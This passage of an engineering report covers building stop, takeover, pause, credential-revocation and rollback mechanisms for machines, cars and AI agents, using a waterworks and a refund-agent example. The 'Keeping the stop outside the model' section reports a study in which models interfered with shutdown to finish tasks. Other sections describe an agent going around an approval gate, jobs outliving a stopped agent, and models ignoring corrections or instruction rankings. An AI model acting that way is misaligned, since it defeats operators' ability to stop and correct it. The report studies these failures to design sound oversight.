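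Even specialists have trouble defining when the interval starts and ends. In Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* (2025), a member of the committee for IEC 61511, the process industry's functional-safety standard, said that people often misuse the term "process safety time". He said that its definition was only partially helpful for setting response times and that the committee was working on a new term, "maximum equipment response time". Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, starts timing when the measured value reaches the point that triggers the safety function, because the moment of the original failure may be impossible to determine, as it is with the slime, which built up gradually. According to *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024), car engineers can record when a fault occurs but rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazardous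 event begins. A requirement for an AI system should therefore define both ends of the interval by events a tester can observe. At the waterworks, timing could start when the water entering the tank first exceeds the chlorine limit.

ISO 26262 asks engineers to partition the interval but gives very little guidance on how, according to *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019). A common rule of thumb in the process industries is that the equipment should respond within half the process safety time. Dearden considers this somewhat arbitrary. The margin allows for slower responses as valves foul and sensors age, and he calculates that the rule covers an increase in response time of about 7% a year, compounded over ten years. He prefers to estimate the response times of the sensor, the logic and the valve at the end of their service life and check that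 their sum fits within the process safety time. At 7% a year, a valve that closes in five minutes when new takes about ten minutes after ten years, which would reduce the margin at the waterworks from 70 minutes to 65. This calculation covers only ageing equipment, so a requirement that relies on a person also needs something like NRC's allowance for operator errors.

### How often the override may fail

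Engineers express the reliability of a rarely used safety function as its probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it fails when somebody needs it. The permitted value follows from how often the plant can tolerate the hazardous event:

$$\text{PFD}_{\max} = \frac{f_{\text{tolerable}}}{f_{\text{demand}} \times P_{\text{others}}}$$

Here $f_{\text{tolerable}}$ is the tolerable frequency of the event, $f_{\text{demand}}$ is how often the situation arises, and $P_{\text{others}}$ is the probability that all the other safeguards fail.

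Rajeshkumar (2026), in *Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety*, works through a case in which an operator closes the wrong valve once every ten years, an alarm and the response to it fail one time in ten, and the resulting accident is tolerable once in a thousand years. The automatic trip behind the alarm can therefore be allowed to fail at most one time in ten. However, the operator who closed the valve also appears to be the one who responds to the alarm, and Rajeshkumar's conditions require a different person. If the alarm is not counted as protection, the trip can be allowed to fail at most one time in a hundred.

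Suppose the waterworks has a dosing fault every two years, and overdosed water must reach the town no more than once in 200 years. With no other safeguard, the override can fail at most once in 100 faults, which is a demanding target for a human operator. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives 0.1 as the typical probability that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action. Exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training may reduce this to 0.01, but no lower.

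An ordinary night shift would therefore be about ten times too unreliable. The company could add a second chlorine sensor that closes the tank outlet automatically. If this safeguard fails no more than one time in ten, the operator needs to succeed only nine times in ten. But multiplying the two failure probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. They aren't independent if both safeguards use the same valve, because a stuck valve would make both fail.

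The success rate applies to the whole chain, in which HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* includes the sensor, the alarm, the operator's response and the equipment that carries it out. If a company claims that the chain reduces risk by more than a factor of ten, HSE classes the chain as a safety instrumented system, which must meet stricter engineering standards.

HSE uses probability of failure on demand (PFD) only for functions that the plant needs at most once a year. For functions needed more often, it uses failures per hour, and many AI systems probably belong in this second group. An override that works nine times out of ten will fail about five times a year if operators need it every week.

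At the waterworks, with the automatic sensor in place, "a human can stop the system" could become:

> When water entering the tank exceeds the chlorine limit, the operator on shift can stop the dosing pump and close the tank outlet without further authorisation. In at least nine of ten cases, the pump is off and the outlet is closed within four hours of the water exceeding the limit, with the minimum night crew and with the dosing software unresponsive.

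A tester can now run the exercise and find that the plant fails it, although it takes more than ten trials to establish a rate of nine in ten with much confidence.

### A constructed example: the refund agent

In this hypothetical example, an online shop uses an AI agent that pays two refunds per second, each of up to 50 euros. After an update, the agent starts approving invalid claims. The safe state is that no more money leaves the shop's account, and the shop can tolerate a loss of 1,000 euros. In the worst case, every payment is invalid and for the full 50 euros, so the loss reaches this limit after 20 payments. At two payments per second, the time to harm is 10 seconds.

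An alert reaches the operator after 30 seconds. She needs 45 seconds to decide and 5 seconds to engage the stop, and payments already in the queue continue for another 10 seconds. In those 90 seconds, 180 payments go out and the shop loses 9,000 euros. Training the operator cannot bring the total within the shop's 10-second limit, because detection alone takes 30 seconds and the queue alone takes all 10. Rajeshkumar also gives 10 seconds as an example of a process safety time that is too short for manual action and makes automation mandatory.

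The shop can slow the payments down, stop them automatically, or hold them for a time before sending. The table compares these remedies for an operator who takes the expected 90 seconds and for one who takes twice as long.

| Arrangement | Loss after 90 s | Loss after 180 s | Maximum refunds per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human stop alone | 9,000 euros | 18,000 euros | 7,200 |
| Rate cap of 20 payments in 90 s | 1,000 euros | 2,000 euros | 800 |
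| Automatic spending limit of 1,000 euros | 1,000 euros | 1,000 euros | 7,200, until the limit stops the agent |
| Five-minute delay before settlement | None | None | 7,200, each five minutes late |

The rate cap raises the time to harm from 10 seconds to 90, which equals the intervention time and leaves no margin. If the counter resets every 90 seconds, the agent can pay 20 refunds just before a reset and 20 just after it, so the cap has to apply to any 90-second period. The cap also cuts the peak refund rate to one-ninth of the original. This would hardly affect a shop that pays a few hundred refunds a day, but it would noticeably slow one that is clearing a large backlog after Christmas.

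A spending limit works however slow the operator is. The machine stops itself first and only then calls a person, an arrangement that *The Law of Stop* describes as sometimes the safest. But valid refunds also count towards the limit. At full speed and 50 euros each, they would reach it every 10 seconds, so somebody would have to renew it 360 times an hour. The shop could count only refunds without a matching return parcel, but the limit would then not protect against faults in the matching.

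With delayed settlement, the agent approves refunds at full speed, but the system holds each payment for five minutes. The operator can cancel any payment still on hold, provided that the stop also applies to those payments. A delay of 80 seconds would just meet the 1,000-euro limit, and the rest is margin. The delay helps only if somebody notices the fault in time, which won't happen if it first shows up in the evening accounts. Delayed settlement still looks like the best choice for most shops, because customers rarely need a refund within five minutes. A daily spending cap set well above normal volume could then limit the losses from faults that nobody notices.

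### Approval beforehand, live intervention or later reversal

The inequality also helps decide when a person should intervene. Live intervention is suitable if the time to harm is comfortably longer than the intervention time. Some actions, such as publishing a trade secret or deleting the only copy of a database, do all their harm at once, so a person can prevent it only by acting beforehand. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that stop switches and rollbacks might not work for AI agents that take consequential and irreversible actions.

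Under prior approval, nothing happens until a person agrees, so a slow response only delays the action. Delay can itself be dangerous, for example when a patient needs insulin now. People also often cannot check every action, as AESIA concedes, so *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends matching the form of oversight to the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) replayed 1,209 harmless agent runs under a rule that requires approval when an action may be hard to undo. The rule would have triggered 1,904 requests, or one for roughly every five actions the agents took. An operator who sees that many requests may stop reading them.

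Requiring approval for a narrower set of actions can still help. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studied agents that damage correct work while trying to fix mistakes that users falsely accuse them of making. A gate blocked irreversible actions until the agent cited checkable evidence or the user confirmed a second time. In pooled runs of GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, the gate cut this over-correction by about 72%. A written instruction to present evidence first cut it by about 69% without any gate, so asking for evidence may account for most of the benefit. The gate is still the better choice for an action that must never go wrong, because it does not rely on the agent following the instruction.

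Reversing an agent's actions later leaves it free to work, but some actions can't be fully reversed. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's working context, which a developer can always roll back, from its effects on the world, which are only partly reversible. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration. The system must have a full record of the earlier state, the party undoing the action must be able to restore that state alone, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. A refund that has reached the customer's bank fails the last two. The shop can ask for the money back, but that is compensation and may not succeed.

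Restoration can also do damage. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved copy of a file that somebody else had since edited, the later edits were lost. Their classification of agent tools should be treated as a draft, since a reviewer agreed with only 75 of 148 ratings and mostly considered the actions harder to undo than rated. When the classifier does not recognise an action, Waghmare and Sufi treat it as irreversible, which is a sensible default.

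Few ready-made tools can reverse an agent's actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents with persistent memory and found that only 27 offered any rollback. Even fewer offered a way to undo external effects such as payments. *AIR* (2026), a system that detects and repairs incidents caused by agents, typically took about as long to respond, including restoring the environment, as the agent had taken to do the task. A requirement that relies on reversal therefore needs its own deadline, with a generous allowance for settling. One way to combine approval with reversal is to work out the recovery steps before the action, as *POLAR* (2026) does, so that the person approving it can check whether recovery is possible.

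### Hazards without a clear deadline

Harm that builds up slowly has no obvious deadline for intervention, but a limit on the total harm can set one. Suppose a bank's scoring system handles 200 loan applications a day and, after an update, wrongly refuses an extra 1% of applicants, or two people a day. If the bank tolerates 20 such refusals, the time to harm is ten days. Detecting the problem may take longer than that.

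With a normal refusal rate of 30%, the bank expects 600 refusals in ten days, and chance alone typically moves this figure by about 20 in either direction, so an extra 20 would hardly stand out. The excess would take about 42 days to reach twice the typical chance variation, a common rough threshold for taking a change seriously, and by then the system would have wrongly refused 84 people. Watching the refusal rate is therefore too slow. Staff could instead re-examine the refusals, about 62 a day, and would probably find wrong ones within the first few days. The bank can also reopen every refusal since the update, but this comes too late for an applicant who has already lost the house.

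Learned systems cause a more basic problem, because the procedure covers only hazards that somebody has listed. ISO/IEC TS 8200 recommends that designers identify the target states during design and verify that the system can reach them. They can do this for "pump off", but they cannot list every state from which a deep learning model might have to reach it. Limiting the system's effects helps, since a cap on money leaving the account works whatever went wrong inside the agent. An agent that can also send emails or change prices can do harm that the cap does not cover, so each of those permissions needs its own limit or prior approval.

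The frequency of demand is just as uncertain. A new model has no record of how often it needs correcting, and the previous version's record may not apply after an update. If the waterworks pessimistically assumed one dosing fault a month, and still tolerated overdosed water reaching the town only once in 200 years, its safeguards together could fail only about once in 2,400 faults. On HSE's figures, no operator is that reliable, so the plant would need automatic protection at least until it had evidence that faults were rarer.

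## Building the means to stop, take over and undo

The waterworks requirement calls for a way to stop the pump and close the outlet even when the dosing software has frozen. Mechanisms range from a switch in the pump's power cable to a command for the software to stop itself. They act on different parts of the system, leave it in different states and fail in different ways, so a designer can't choose between them on speed alone.

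### The emergency stop

Machine builders have the longest experience with stop functions. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), better known as ISO 13850, defines an emergency stop as a function that a person starts with a single action to avert or reduce a hazard. It must be available at all times and override all other functions in every operating mode, without impairing other protective functions such as releasing a trapped person. After someone presses the button, no start command may work on the stopped operations until a person deliberately resets the device, and the reset itself must not start the machine.

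The designer must also build the stop so that nobody has to think about its effects before using it. At the waterworks, an operator with separate controls for the pump and the outlet valve has to remember to close the valve first, because overdosed water keeps flowing towards the town until she does. ISO allows for a predetermined shutdown sequence, so the designer could work out the order in advance and provide one button that closes the valve and then stops the pump. The operator would then only have to decide whether to press it.

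By default, each emergency stop covers the whole machine. ISO permits smaller sections where stopping all linked machinery would create new hazards or disrupt production unnecessarily, but people must be able to tell which section each button stops. A company that runs forty AI agents on one platform has the same choice. A button that stops all forty is easy to find, but operators may hesitate to press it for a fault in one agent because it would also stop the other thirty-nine.

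ISO classifies the emergency stop as a complement to other safeguards and forbids using it as a substitute for them. This is consistent with HSE's figures for operator error.

### Three ways to stop a machine

The electrical standard IEC 60204-1 defines three categories of stop. A category 0 stop immediately cuts power to the machine's actuators, such as its motors. A category 1 stop keeps the power on to bring the machine to a controlled halt, then cuts it. A category 2 stop brings the machine to a controlled halt and leaves the power on. According to *Stop-categories (EN 60204)*, a note from the motor-drive maker Lenze, a motor coasts down or a mechanical brake stops it after a category 0 stop, whereas the drive keeps monitoring the motor's position after a category 2 stop. American factories use the same categories under the standard NFPA 79, as Control Design's *how machines stop in emergency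 situations* explains.

According to the standard, as reproduced in a manual from the motor maker JVL, an emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, depending on a risk assessment. Category 0 cuts the power immediately, so it needs very little to work, but cutting the power can itself be dangerous. Category 1 relies on the drive for a few more seconds, so it may fail if the drive is the faulty part.

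If a robot arm holding an engine block above a workbench loses power, for example, usually only the brake inside the motor keeps the arm up. DGUV's *Gravity-loaded axes* (2021), guidance from Germany's statutory accident insurers, warns that wear or oil can weaken this brake until the load sinks or falls. Where somebody could briefly reach under the load, DGUV recommends an automatic brake test at least every eight hours or once a shift. If people have to work underneath, it recommends a second, redundant device to hold the load.

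A brake that passes a test by holding a stationary load may still take longer than expected to stop a moving one, because the two tasks depend on different physical characteristics. DGUV therefore prefers a category 1 stop, in which the motor does the braking and the brake only has to hold. This also reduces wear.

Smaller robots have other problems. Mecademic's *Safety* documentation notes that three joints of one arm have no holding brakes, so they can sink slowly and bring a tool such as a syringe needle into contact with the operator, though she can easily push the arm away if it pins her hand. Brakes can also cause trouble if they engage suddenly. Schneider Electric's *Run-On Motions of the Robot for Risk Analysis* warns that the company's robot leaves the planned path when the control system loses power and the brakes engage. The company recommends a battery-backed supply so that the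 robot can still make a controlled stop, and any other system that needs energy to stop should also have its own reserve.

According to Universal Robots' *Safe Brake System*, the company's arms check after an emergency stop whether the brakes have engaged. If they haven't, the motors stay powered and hold the arm still until an operator switches the arm off in a controlled way. This is sensible for an arm with a heavy load, but it makes cutting the power depend on the check. A faulty check could therefore leave power on in an arm that a technician assumes is unpowered.

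An enabling device lets a machine move only while a person actively permits it. OSHA, the American workplace-safety agency, describes a version with three positions, in which the robot moves only while the operator holds the device in the middle one. The robot stops if she lets go, as she might if she fainted, or squeezes harder, as she might if she panicked. Somebody has to hold the device the whole time, so it suits programming a robot but not routine operation.

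### Takeover and fallback in automated driving

Stopping at once is a poor option for a car at 130 km/h on a motorway, and the driver may not be ready to steer. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out how cars with automated lane keeping systems should handle this. These systems steer, accelerate and brake for long periods without driver input. They may operate only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The regulation has been in force since January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to it. The 2023 version raised the speed limit from the original 60 km/h to 130 km/h.

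When the system meets a situation it can't handle, it issues a transition demand, which asks the driver to take over. The demand combines a visual signal with a sound, a vibration or both. The car keeps driving itself in the meantime. Within 4 seconds the system must escalate the warning and, unless the car is stationary, include a vibration or another signal the driver can feel. If the driver still does not respond, the system begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, but no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand starts. It switches on the hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, normally aiming for a deceleration of no more than 4 metres per second squared. After a severe failure of the system or the vehicle, it may start the manoeuvre immediately.

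At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in 10 seconds. Braking at 4 metres per second squared then takes another 9 seconds and about 160 metres. If the car doesn't slow down during the transition demand, it needs at least 19 seconds and 520 metres to stop without the driver's help. When the system knows about an event in advance, such as the end of a suitable stretch of road, it has to issue the demand early enough for the car to stop before reaching it. It cannot do that for a load that has just fallen off a lorry, so it must be able to brake hard or swerve without waiting for the driver.

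The system also has to check that the driver is available to take over. It issues a transition demand if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second. It must also warn the driver if it hasn't detected at least two separate signs of availability, such as blinking or deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds. After at most 15 seconds of warning, it issues the demand.

Much of the regulation is meant to prevent moments when nobody is steering. If the driver brakes harder than the system does, the car slows down, but the system switches off only if she is also holding the steering wheel. If she isn't, the system keeps steering and asks her to take over. Once she has switched it off, no other function that continuously steers or controls the speed may start automatically, so she shouldn't mistakenly believe that the car is still doing part of the driving.

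The regulation's detailed rules limit the driver's ability to override the system, although its introduction says the driver can always do so. The system may weaken or suppress a driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision, and it may delay its own deactivation during an emergency manoeuvre. This protects a startled driver who wrenches the wheel towards a lorry. But if the system has detected a lorry that isn't there, it may block a correction the driver needs to make. An engineer who writes "the driver can override at any time" into a requirement should decide whether it is worse to let a driver steer into a collision or to block a necessary correction.

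The minimum risk manoeuvre brings the car to a standstill, which is not necessarily safe. The car should stop where the risk is lowest under the circumstances, and a system may operate above 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during the manoeuvre. A slower system may stop in its own lane, where another vehicle could hit it, so "minimum risk" is a more accurate name than "safe stop". After stopping, the car stays where it is until somebody moves it manually, and the driver has to restart the engine before using the system again.

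The weakest point is probably that the failing system must also carry out the fallback. Under the United Nations text, if a severe failure leaves the system unable to meet the requirements, it must still aim to make a safe handover possible. A second controller with its own power supply could help, provided it doesn't rely on the failed sensor.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing 737 MAX crews had a manual override for the fault behind the two crashes that killed 346 people in October 2018 and March 2019. The fault was in MCAS, conventional flight-control software with no machine learning. When a sensor showed the nose too high, MCAS pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It used only one sensor at a time, and in both accidents that sensor gave a false reading. Two cut-out switches between the pilots could disconnect the electric motor that moved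 the stabiliser, and the pilots could then move it by hand with a wheel beside their seats.

The day before the first crash, a different crew had the same fault in the same aircraft, used the switches and landed safely. The crew of Lion Air Flight 610 did not use them. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times with the electric trim switch on his control column, but MCAS could start again a few seconds after he released the switch. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual, and the false reading set off several other warnings at the same time.

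The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 used the cut-out switches. By then the aircraft was flying very fast with the stabiliser tilted well out of position, and the force of the air made the hand wheel too hard to turn. The flight data suggest that the crew then reconnected the motor to move the stabiliser. This also reconnected MCAS, which pushed the nose down again. American investigators later argued that the crew could have recovered by following the existing procedures, which included managing the aircraft's speed. Even if they are right, the override worked only within a certain range of speeds, and the pilots had to bring the aircraft into that range during an emergency.

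In ISO/IEC's terms, the switches offered the wrong span of control, because the crew needed to disconnect MCAS but keep the motor. On the previous generation of the 737, one of the two switches disconnected only the automatic commands and left the pilots' electric trim working, but on the MAX each switch disconnected both.

Before regulators allowed the aircraft to fly again, Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares two sensors, acts only once per event and never pushes further than the pilots can counter with the control column alone. These changes make pilots less likely to need the cut-out switches. For other systems, the requirement should state the conditions under which an override has to work, such as the highest speed or the heaviest load, because a control that works in normal conditions may be useless in the emergency it is meant for.

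### Pausing an agent and holding its actions

The three stop categories have rough equivalents for a software agent. Killing the agent's process resembles category 0, letting it finish its current transaction before killing it resembles category 1, and pausing it resembles category 2.

A typical agent works in a loop. The language model proposes an action, a surrounding program called the harness carries it out, and the model receives the result and proposes the next action. The harness is the natural place to build in a pause. Before each action, it checks whether an operator has asked it to wait, and if so it stops and saves the agent's progress. The agent keeps its memory and its access, so the operator can investigate a suspicion without losing the agent's work.

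A pause of this kind takes effect only between steps. If the current step is a script that deletes ten thousand records, the harness may not reach its next check until they are gone. If the harness hangs, it never reaches the check.

Resuming carries risks too. In LangGraph, a popular open-source framework for agents, a step that pauses for human input restarts from the beginning when it resumes. If the refund agent from the last section pays a customer early in such a step and then pauses, it may pay her again when it resumes. Developers can prevent this by giving each refund a unique number and having the payment service reject duplicates. The agent should also check whether its information is still current, since a colleague may have refunded the customer by phone during the pause.

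An approval gate holds one proposed action before it affects the outside world, while the rest of the system waits or carries on. Approval should apply only to the exact action proposed. For a payment, this means the amount and recipient cannot change after approval. If nobody answers, the request should lapse.

The most likely weakness of an approval gate is a second route to the same effect. Suppose the harness asks for approval whenever the agent uses its refund tool, but the agent can also run commands on the server. The agent could then call the payment service directly, perhaps only because the refund tool returned an error and it tried another way. Placing the gate in the payment service closes this route, because every payment passes through that service.

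### Cutting off access

Revoking an agent's credentials, such as its passwords and access tokens, removes the access they gave it but leaves the agent running. For example, the agent may keep requesting refunds, but the payment service rejects them. This also works when nobody knows how many copies of the agent exist, provided they all use those credentials.

Revoking an agent's access may not stop it immediately, because many services accept a temporary token until it expires, without checking with the issuer that it is still valid. If the refund agent holds such a token with 15 minutes left, it can make another 1,800 payments and cost the shop up to 90,000 euros, 90 times the loss the shop can tolerate. Tokens that last only a few seconds would put a heavy load on the login service, so it is better for the payment service to check a block list before each payment.

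Each agent should also have its own credentials. If the agent shares an account with the checkout page, revoking that account stops all of the shop's sales, so the operator will be reluctant to revoke it.

Blocking the agent's network access can cut it off even from services whose credentials nobody has listed. But many firewalls apply a new rule only to new connections, so existing ones may stay open. A complete block may also cut the operator's own link to the agent, leaving the agent out of control as ISO/IEC defines the term. The operator therefore needs a separate route to monitor the agent and send further commands. Requests that an outside service has already accepted will go ahead despite the block.

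### Work that continues after the model has stopped

Stopping the model is often less important than stopping what it has started. By the time the operator acts, the model may have started a script on the same server, assigned another group of customers to a second agent, and scheduled a job for midnight. All of these can continue without the model. On Linux, for example, a child process normally keeps running if the operator kills only the process that started it.

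If everything the agent starts runs inside one container, a closed environment on the server, the operator can end all of it at once. Stopping the container doesn't end jobs on other machines, so the harness should attach an identifier to every job. The operator can then find and cancel all the agent's jobs, including those that haven't started. If the agent can create a job without an identifier, the operator can miss it when stopping the agent.

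A request to cancel delegated work doesn't guarantee that the work stops. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, includes a cancellation message, but under its 2025 specification the recipient may ignore the message if it has already finished the request or can't cancel it. ISO/IEC distinguish between a sufficient condition, which causes a change of state by itself, and a necessary one, which doesn't guarantee the change. Pressing an emergency stop should be a sufficient condition. Because sending a cancellation message isn't one, the stop screen should show "cancelled" only after the tool has confirmed the cancellation.

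Leases are a good way to stop jobs that the operator cannot locate. Each job receives permission to run for, say, 30 seconds and has to keep renewing it. When the operator stops the agent, the renewals end and the remaining jobs' permission expires. A lease is the software counterpart of the enabling device. It works only if something outside the job enforces the expiry, and a fault in the renewal service will also stop healthy jobs.

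In an emergency, the operator should freeze the refund agent's queue and keep its contents for review. Before routine maintenance, engineers drain a queue by refusing new items and letting the existing ones finish, but draining this one would pay out every invalid refund still in it. Even after a freeze, a payment that a worker program has already picked up may still go out. If the operator kills that worker halfway, the queue may also hand the same payment to another worker after the restart, which is a further reason for unique refund numbers.

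For the refund shop, a sensible stop would first block the agent's payments at the payment service and freeze the queue. It would then end the agent's processes, cancel its scheduled jobs and, after that, revoke its credentials. This order stops the money before anyone has found every place the agent is running. Staff can then compare the shop's records with the bank's to see which refunds went out.

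### Reversal and compensation

Stopping an AI system prevents further harm but does not repair the damage it has already done. How much of that damage people can undo depends on how far each action has progressed.

Databases offer the cleanest form of reversal because they can group several changes into a transaction, which takes effect either completely or not at all. If the operator stops the agent halfway through a transaction that marks an order as refunded and reduces the shop's balance, the database discards both changes. Once the transaction is complete, the operator needs a record of the old values to restore them, and restoring them can wipe out later changes, as Waghmare and Sufi found with files.

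A transaction in the shop's database doesn't extend to the customer's bank or inbox. Once a payment or an email has gone out, the shop can only compensate for it by taking a new action to offset it. In 1987, the database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting long jobs into smaller transactions, each with a second transaction that compensates for it if the job fails later.

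Compensation differs from reversal because it does not erase the first action. If the agent has told 500 customers by email that their warranty has ended, a correction only adds a second email. Some customers will read only the first, and one may already have thrown away a broken kettle that was still under warranty. Even when a customer or bank agrees to return a payment, the shop may have to pay fees on both the original transfer and the return.

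Compensating actions can also fail or do harm. Suppose an agent has wrongly refunded 180 customers and somebody instructs it to reclaim the money. The fault that led it to approve invalid claims may now lead it to charge the wrong customers. A separate program with its own credentials should therefore carry out the compensation, especially since the stop has revoked the agent's credentials. A person should approve the list of customers before the program charges them.

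Working out the recovery steps for the warranty emails in advance, as *POLAR* does, would have shown that the emails could not be undone once 500 people had read them. Holding the emails for ten minutes before sending would have been much more useful.

### Keeping the stop outside the model

The simplest way to stop an agent is to tell it to stop. This often works and leaves things tidy, because the model can take its unfinished work into account. But the stop then depends on the model, which may be the faulty part. The model might not process the message until its current step ends, or might misinterpret it. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish found that several leading models sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, even when explicitly instructed not to.

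Robot builders have long separated the stop from the program that moves the robot. OSHA describes limiting devices that restrict how far a robot can move, independently of its control program. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics* requires every robot cell to have a protective stop and an independent emergency stop. For the refund agent, a spending limit that the bank enforces would act as a limiting device, because it holds regardless of what the model proposes or what state the shop's software is in.

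A stop outside the model can still fail if it shares other components with the agent. Suppose the stop button fails one time in 100, but the operator has to sign in through the same login service that the agent uses. If that service is down in one of every 20 emergencies, the operator will be unable to stop the agent in about six of 100. Even a button that never failed would only lower that to five. Shared servers, networks, power supplies and administrator accounts can cause the same problem, and so can a shared sensor, as at the waterworks.

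Complete separation also has a drawback. A stop mechanism with no access to the agent's state can't detect whether the agent is halfway through moving a customer's records from one system to another. Many designs therefore use two stages. The stop mechanism first signals the agent's software to finish or cancel its current transaction. If the software hasn't done so within a fixed time, an outside program cuts it off. The outside program must start the timer itself, because a frozen agent would never report that the time was up. Where even a few seconds would allow serious harm, the designer should leave out the first stage and accept that a transaction may be left incomplete.

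Independence may also let more people and programs stop the system, so the designer has to protect the stop against misuse without making it slow to reach.

The table shows which hazards each mechanism suits. Most systems will need several mechanisms, since one that prevents further harm rarely repairs the harm already done.

| Mechanism | What it acts on | State it leaves | How it can fail | Hazard it suits |
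|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category 0 stop | Power to the motors | No power; brakes hold or parts coast | Load falls; arm leaves its path | Motion that is dangerous only under power |
| Category 1 stop | Motion, then power | Standstill without power | Drive or reserve supply fails while braking | Fast or heavy moving parts |
| Category 2 stop | Motion | Standstill under power | Machine moves again unexpectedly | Routine halts, not emergencies |
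| Takeover with a minimum risk manoeuvre | Steering and speed | Driver in control, or car at a standstill | Driver doesn't respond; fallback shares the failed part | Vehicles that can't safely stop at once |
| Agent pause | The next step | Progress and access intact | Current step continues; resumption repeats an action | Suspicious behaviour that needs a closer look |
| Approval gate | One proposed action | Action on hold, without effect | Second route around the gate | Single actions that nobody can undo |
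| Revoking credentials or network access | The agent's authority and connections | Agent running but unable to act | Old tokens and open connections still work | Misuse of a service by an unknown number of copies |
| Ending processes and scheduled jobs | Present and future work | Nothing running where the stop reaches | Work continues on other machines | Runaway scripts and delegated tasks |
| Freezing a queue | Accepted work that hasn't started | Items kept for review | Items already picked up go out | Backlogs of payments or messages |
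| Rollback | Stored data | Earlier version restored | Later changes disappear | Wrong data that nobody outside has used |
| Compensation | Effects on other people | Old action offset, at best | Others refuse, or have already acted | Payments and emails that have gone out |

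## Steering a language model or agent while it works

Stopping an agent is a crude remedy if most of its work is good. Suppose the refund agent handles claims correctly, except that it accepts photographs of the wrong product as proof of damage. The operator would rather tell it to check that the photographs show the right product than freeze the queue. With a language model, she can type that correction in plain English while the agent keeps running.

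A switch in a pump's power cable cuts the current whatever the dosing software has calculated, but an instruction only adds to the text the model uses to work out its next action. That text also includes the customer's message, the shop's policy and the results of earlier steps. The model may misread the instruction, give more weight to something else, or apply it to one claim and overlook it on the next. Someone therefore has to measure how often the model follows the instruction, for the particular model, wording and situation.

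Even a high compliance rate can be too low. Suppose the operator forbids refunds above 20 euros and the agent obeys 99% of the time. If it handles two claims per second, all for more than 20 euros, it breaks the rule about 72 times an hour. Repeating the instruction may not help much, because a model that has misread a sentence once is likely to misread it again.

### Standing instructions and their rank

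Standing instructions go in the system prompt, which the model receives before any user message. The shop would put its refund limits there. But a customer may then write that the policy has changed and that 80 euros is fine. To help models settle such conflicts, developers train them to give priority to the system prompt, then to the user, and then to text from tools, such as web pages and emails.

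This ranking can work against the operator. If she types "hold all refunds" into the chat window, her message has only a user's rank. If the system prompt tells the agent to pay every valid claim within the hour, a model that follows this ranking perfectly will keep paying. The designer has to give her a channel that outranks the system prompt and decide who else may use it.

Models vary widely in how well they keep to the ranking. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 scenarios in which a lower-ranked instruction conflicted with a higher-ranked one. Overall compliance with the higher-ranked instruction ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. On average, models followed the system prompt over the user 84.6% of the time, and the user over text from a tool 69.6% of the time. All three researchers work for HiddenLayer, a security company with a commercial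 interest in finding such weaknesses, but that interest is unlikely to explain so wide a spread between models.

When the system prompt and the user conflicted, models did worst at following restrictions on which tools they may call. This is a problem because "don't use the refund tool" is one of the instructions an operator is most likely to want to give an agent. Operators shouldn't rely on the model to follow such a restriction, since the harness can block the call instead.

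A model that fails a test with conflicting instructions may have been unable to do the task even without the conflict. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) therefore measures the effect of the conflict by comparing results on each task with and without the conflicting instruction. It covers six languages, which matters to a shop whose system prompt is in English and whose customers write in Polish.

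Some models put the user's instructions above the system prompt, which reverses the intended order. Of the eight models tested in *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), some tended to follow the system prompt and some the user, while for others it made no difference which of the two gave the instruction. The conflicts were over formatting, wording and style, because a program can check these reliably. Models may behave differently when the conflict is about safety.

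A single ranking is also too coarse for many workplaces. In *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), an instruction counts only if its source has authority over that operation at that time. At the waterworks, the night operator might be allowed to stop the dosing but not to raise the chlorine target, and an engineer might be allowed to raise it only during a planned test. The model can't infer such rules from the order of its messages, so the designer has to write them down and enforce the important ones outside the model.

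### Changing the task in mid-run

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, sometimes for several minutes, which gives an operator time to notice a mistake and step in. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) interrupted models working on mathematics and programming problems, at points between 10% and 90% of the reasoning's full length. They either ended the reasoning and demanded an answer, asked the model to hurry, or changed the problem. The main tests used three fairly small models with public weights: Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2.

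When the researchers cut the models' reasoning short, answers were generally better the later the cut came. But after an early cut on a hard problem, the models often kept reasoning inside the answer, which could become ten times as long as usual. In programming tasks, they put the reasoning in code comments. An operator who cuts the reasoning short to get an immediate answer may therefore wait much longer than she expects, and she should allow for this when estimating the settling time.

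Asking models to hurry did little harm on easy problems. On hard ones, some models stopped working through the problem almost immediately and gave a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by up to 30%.

Changing the problem reduced accuracy the most, by up to 60% when the change came late. The researchers altered a detail of each problem and later sent a correction, so a model could reach the right answer only by using the correction. Often the model's output expressed doubt about the correction and continued solving the original version, even though the system prompt had instructed the model to expect and use updates.

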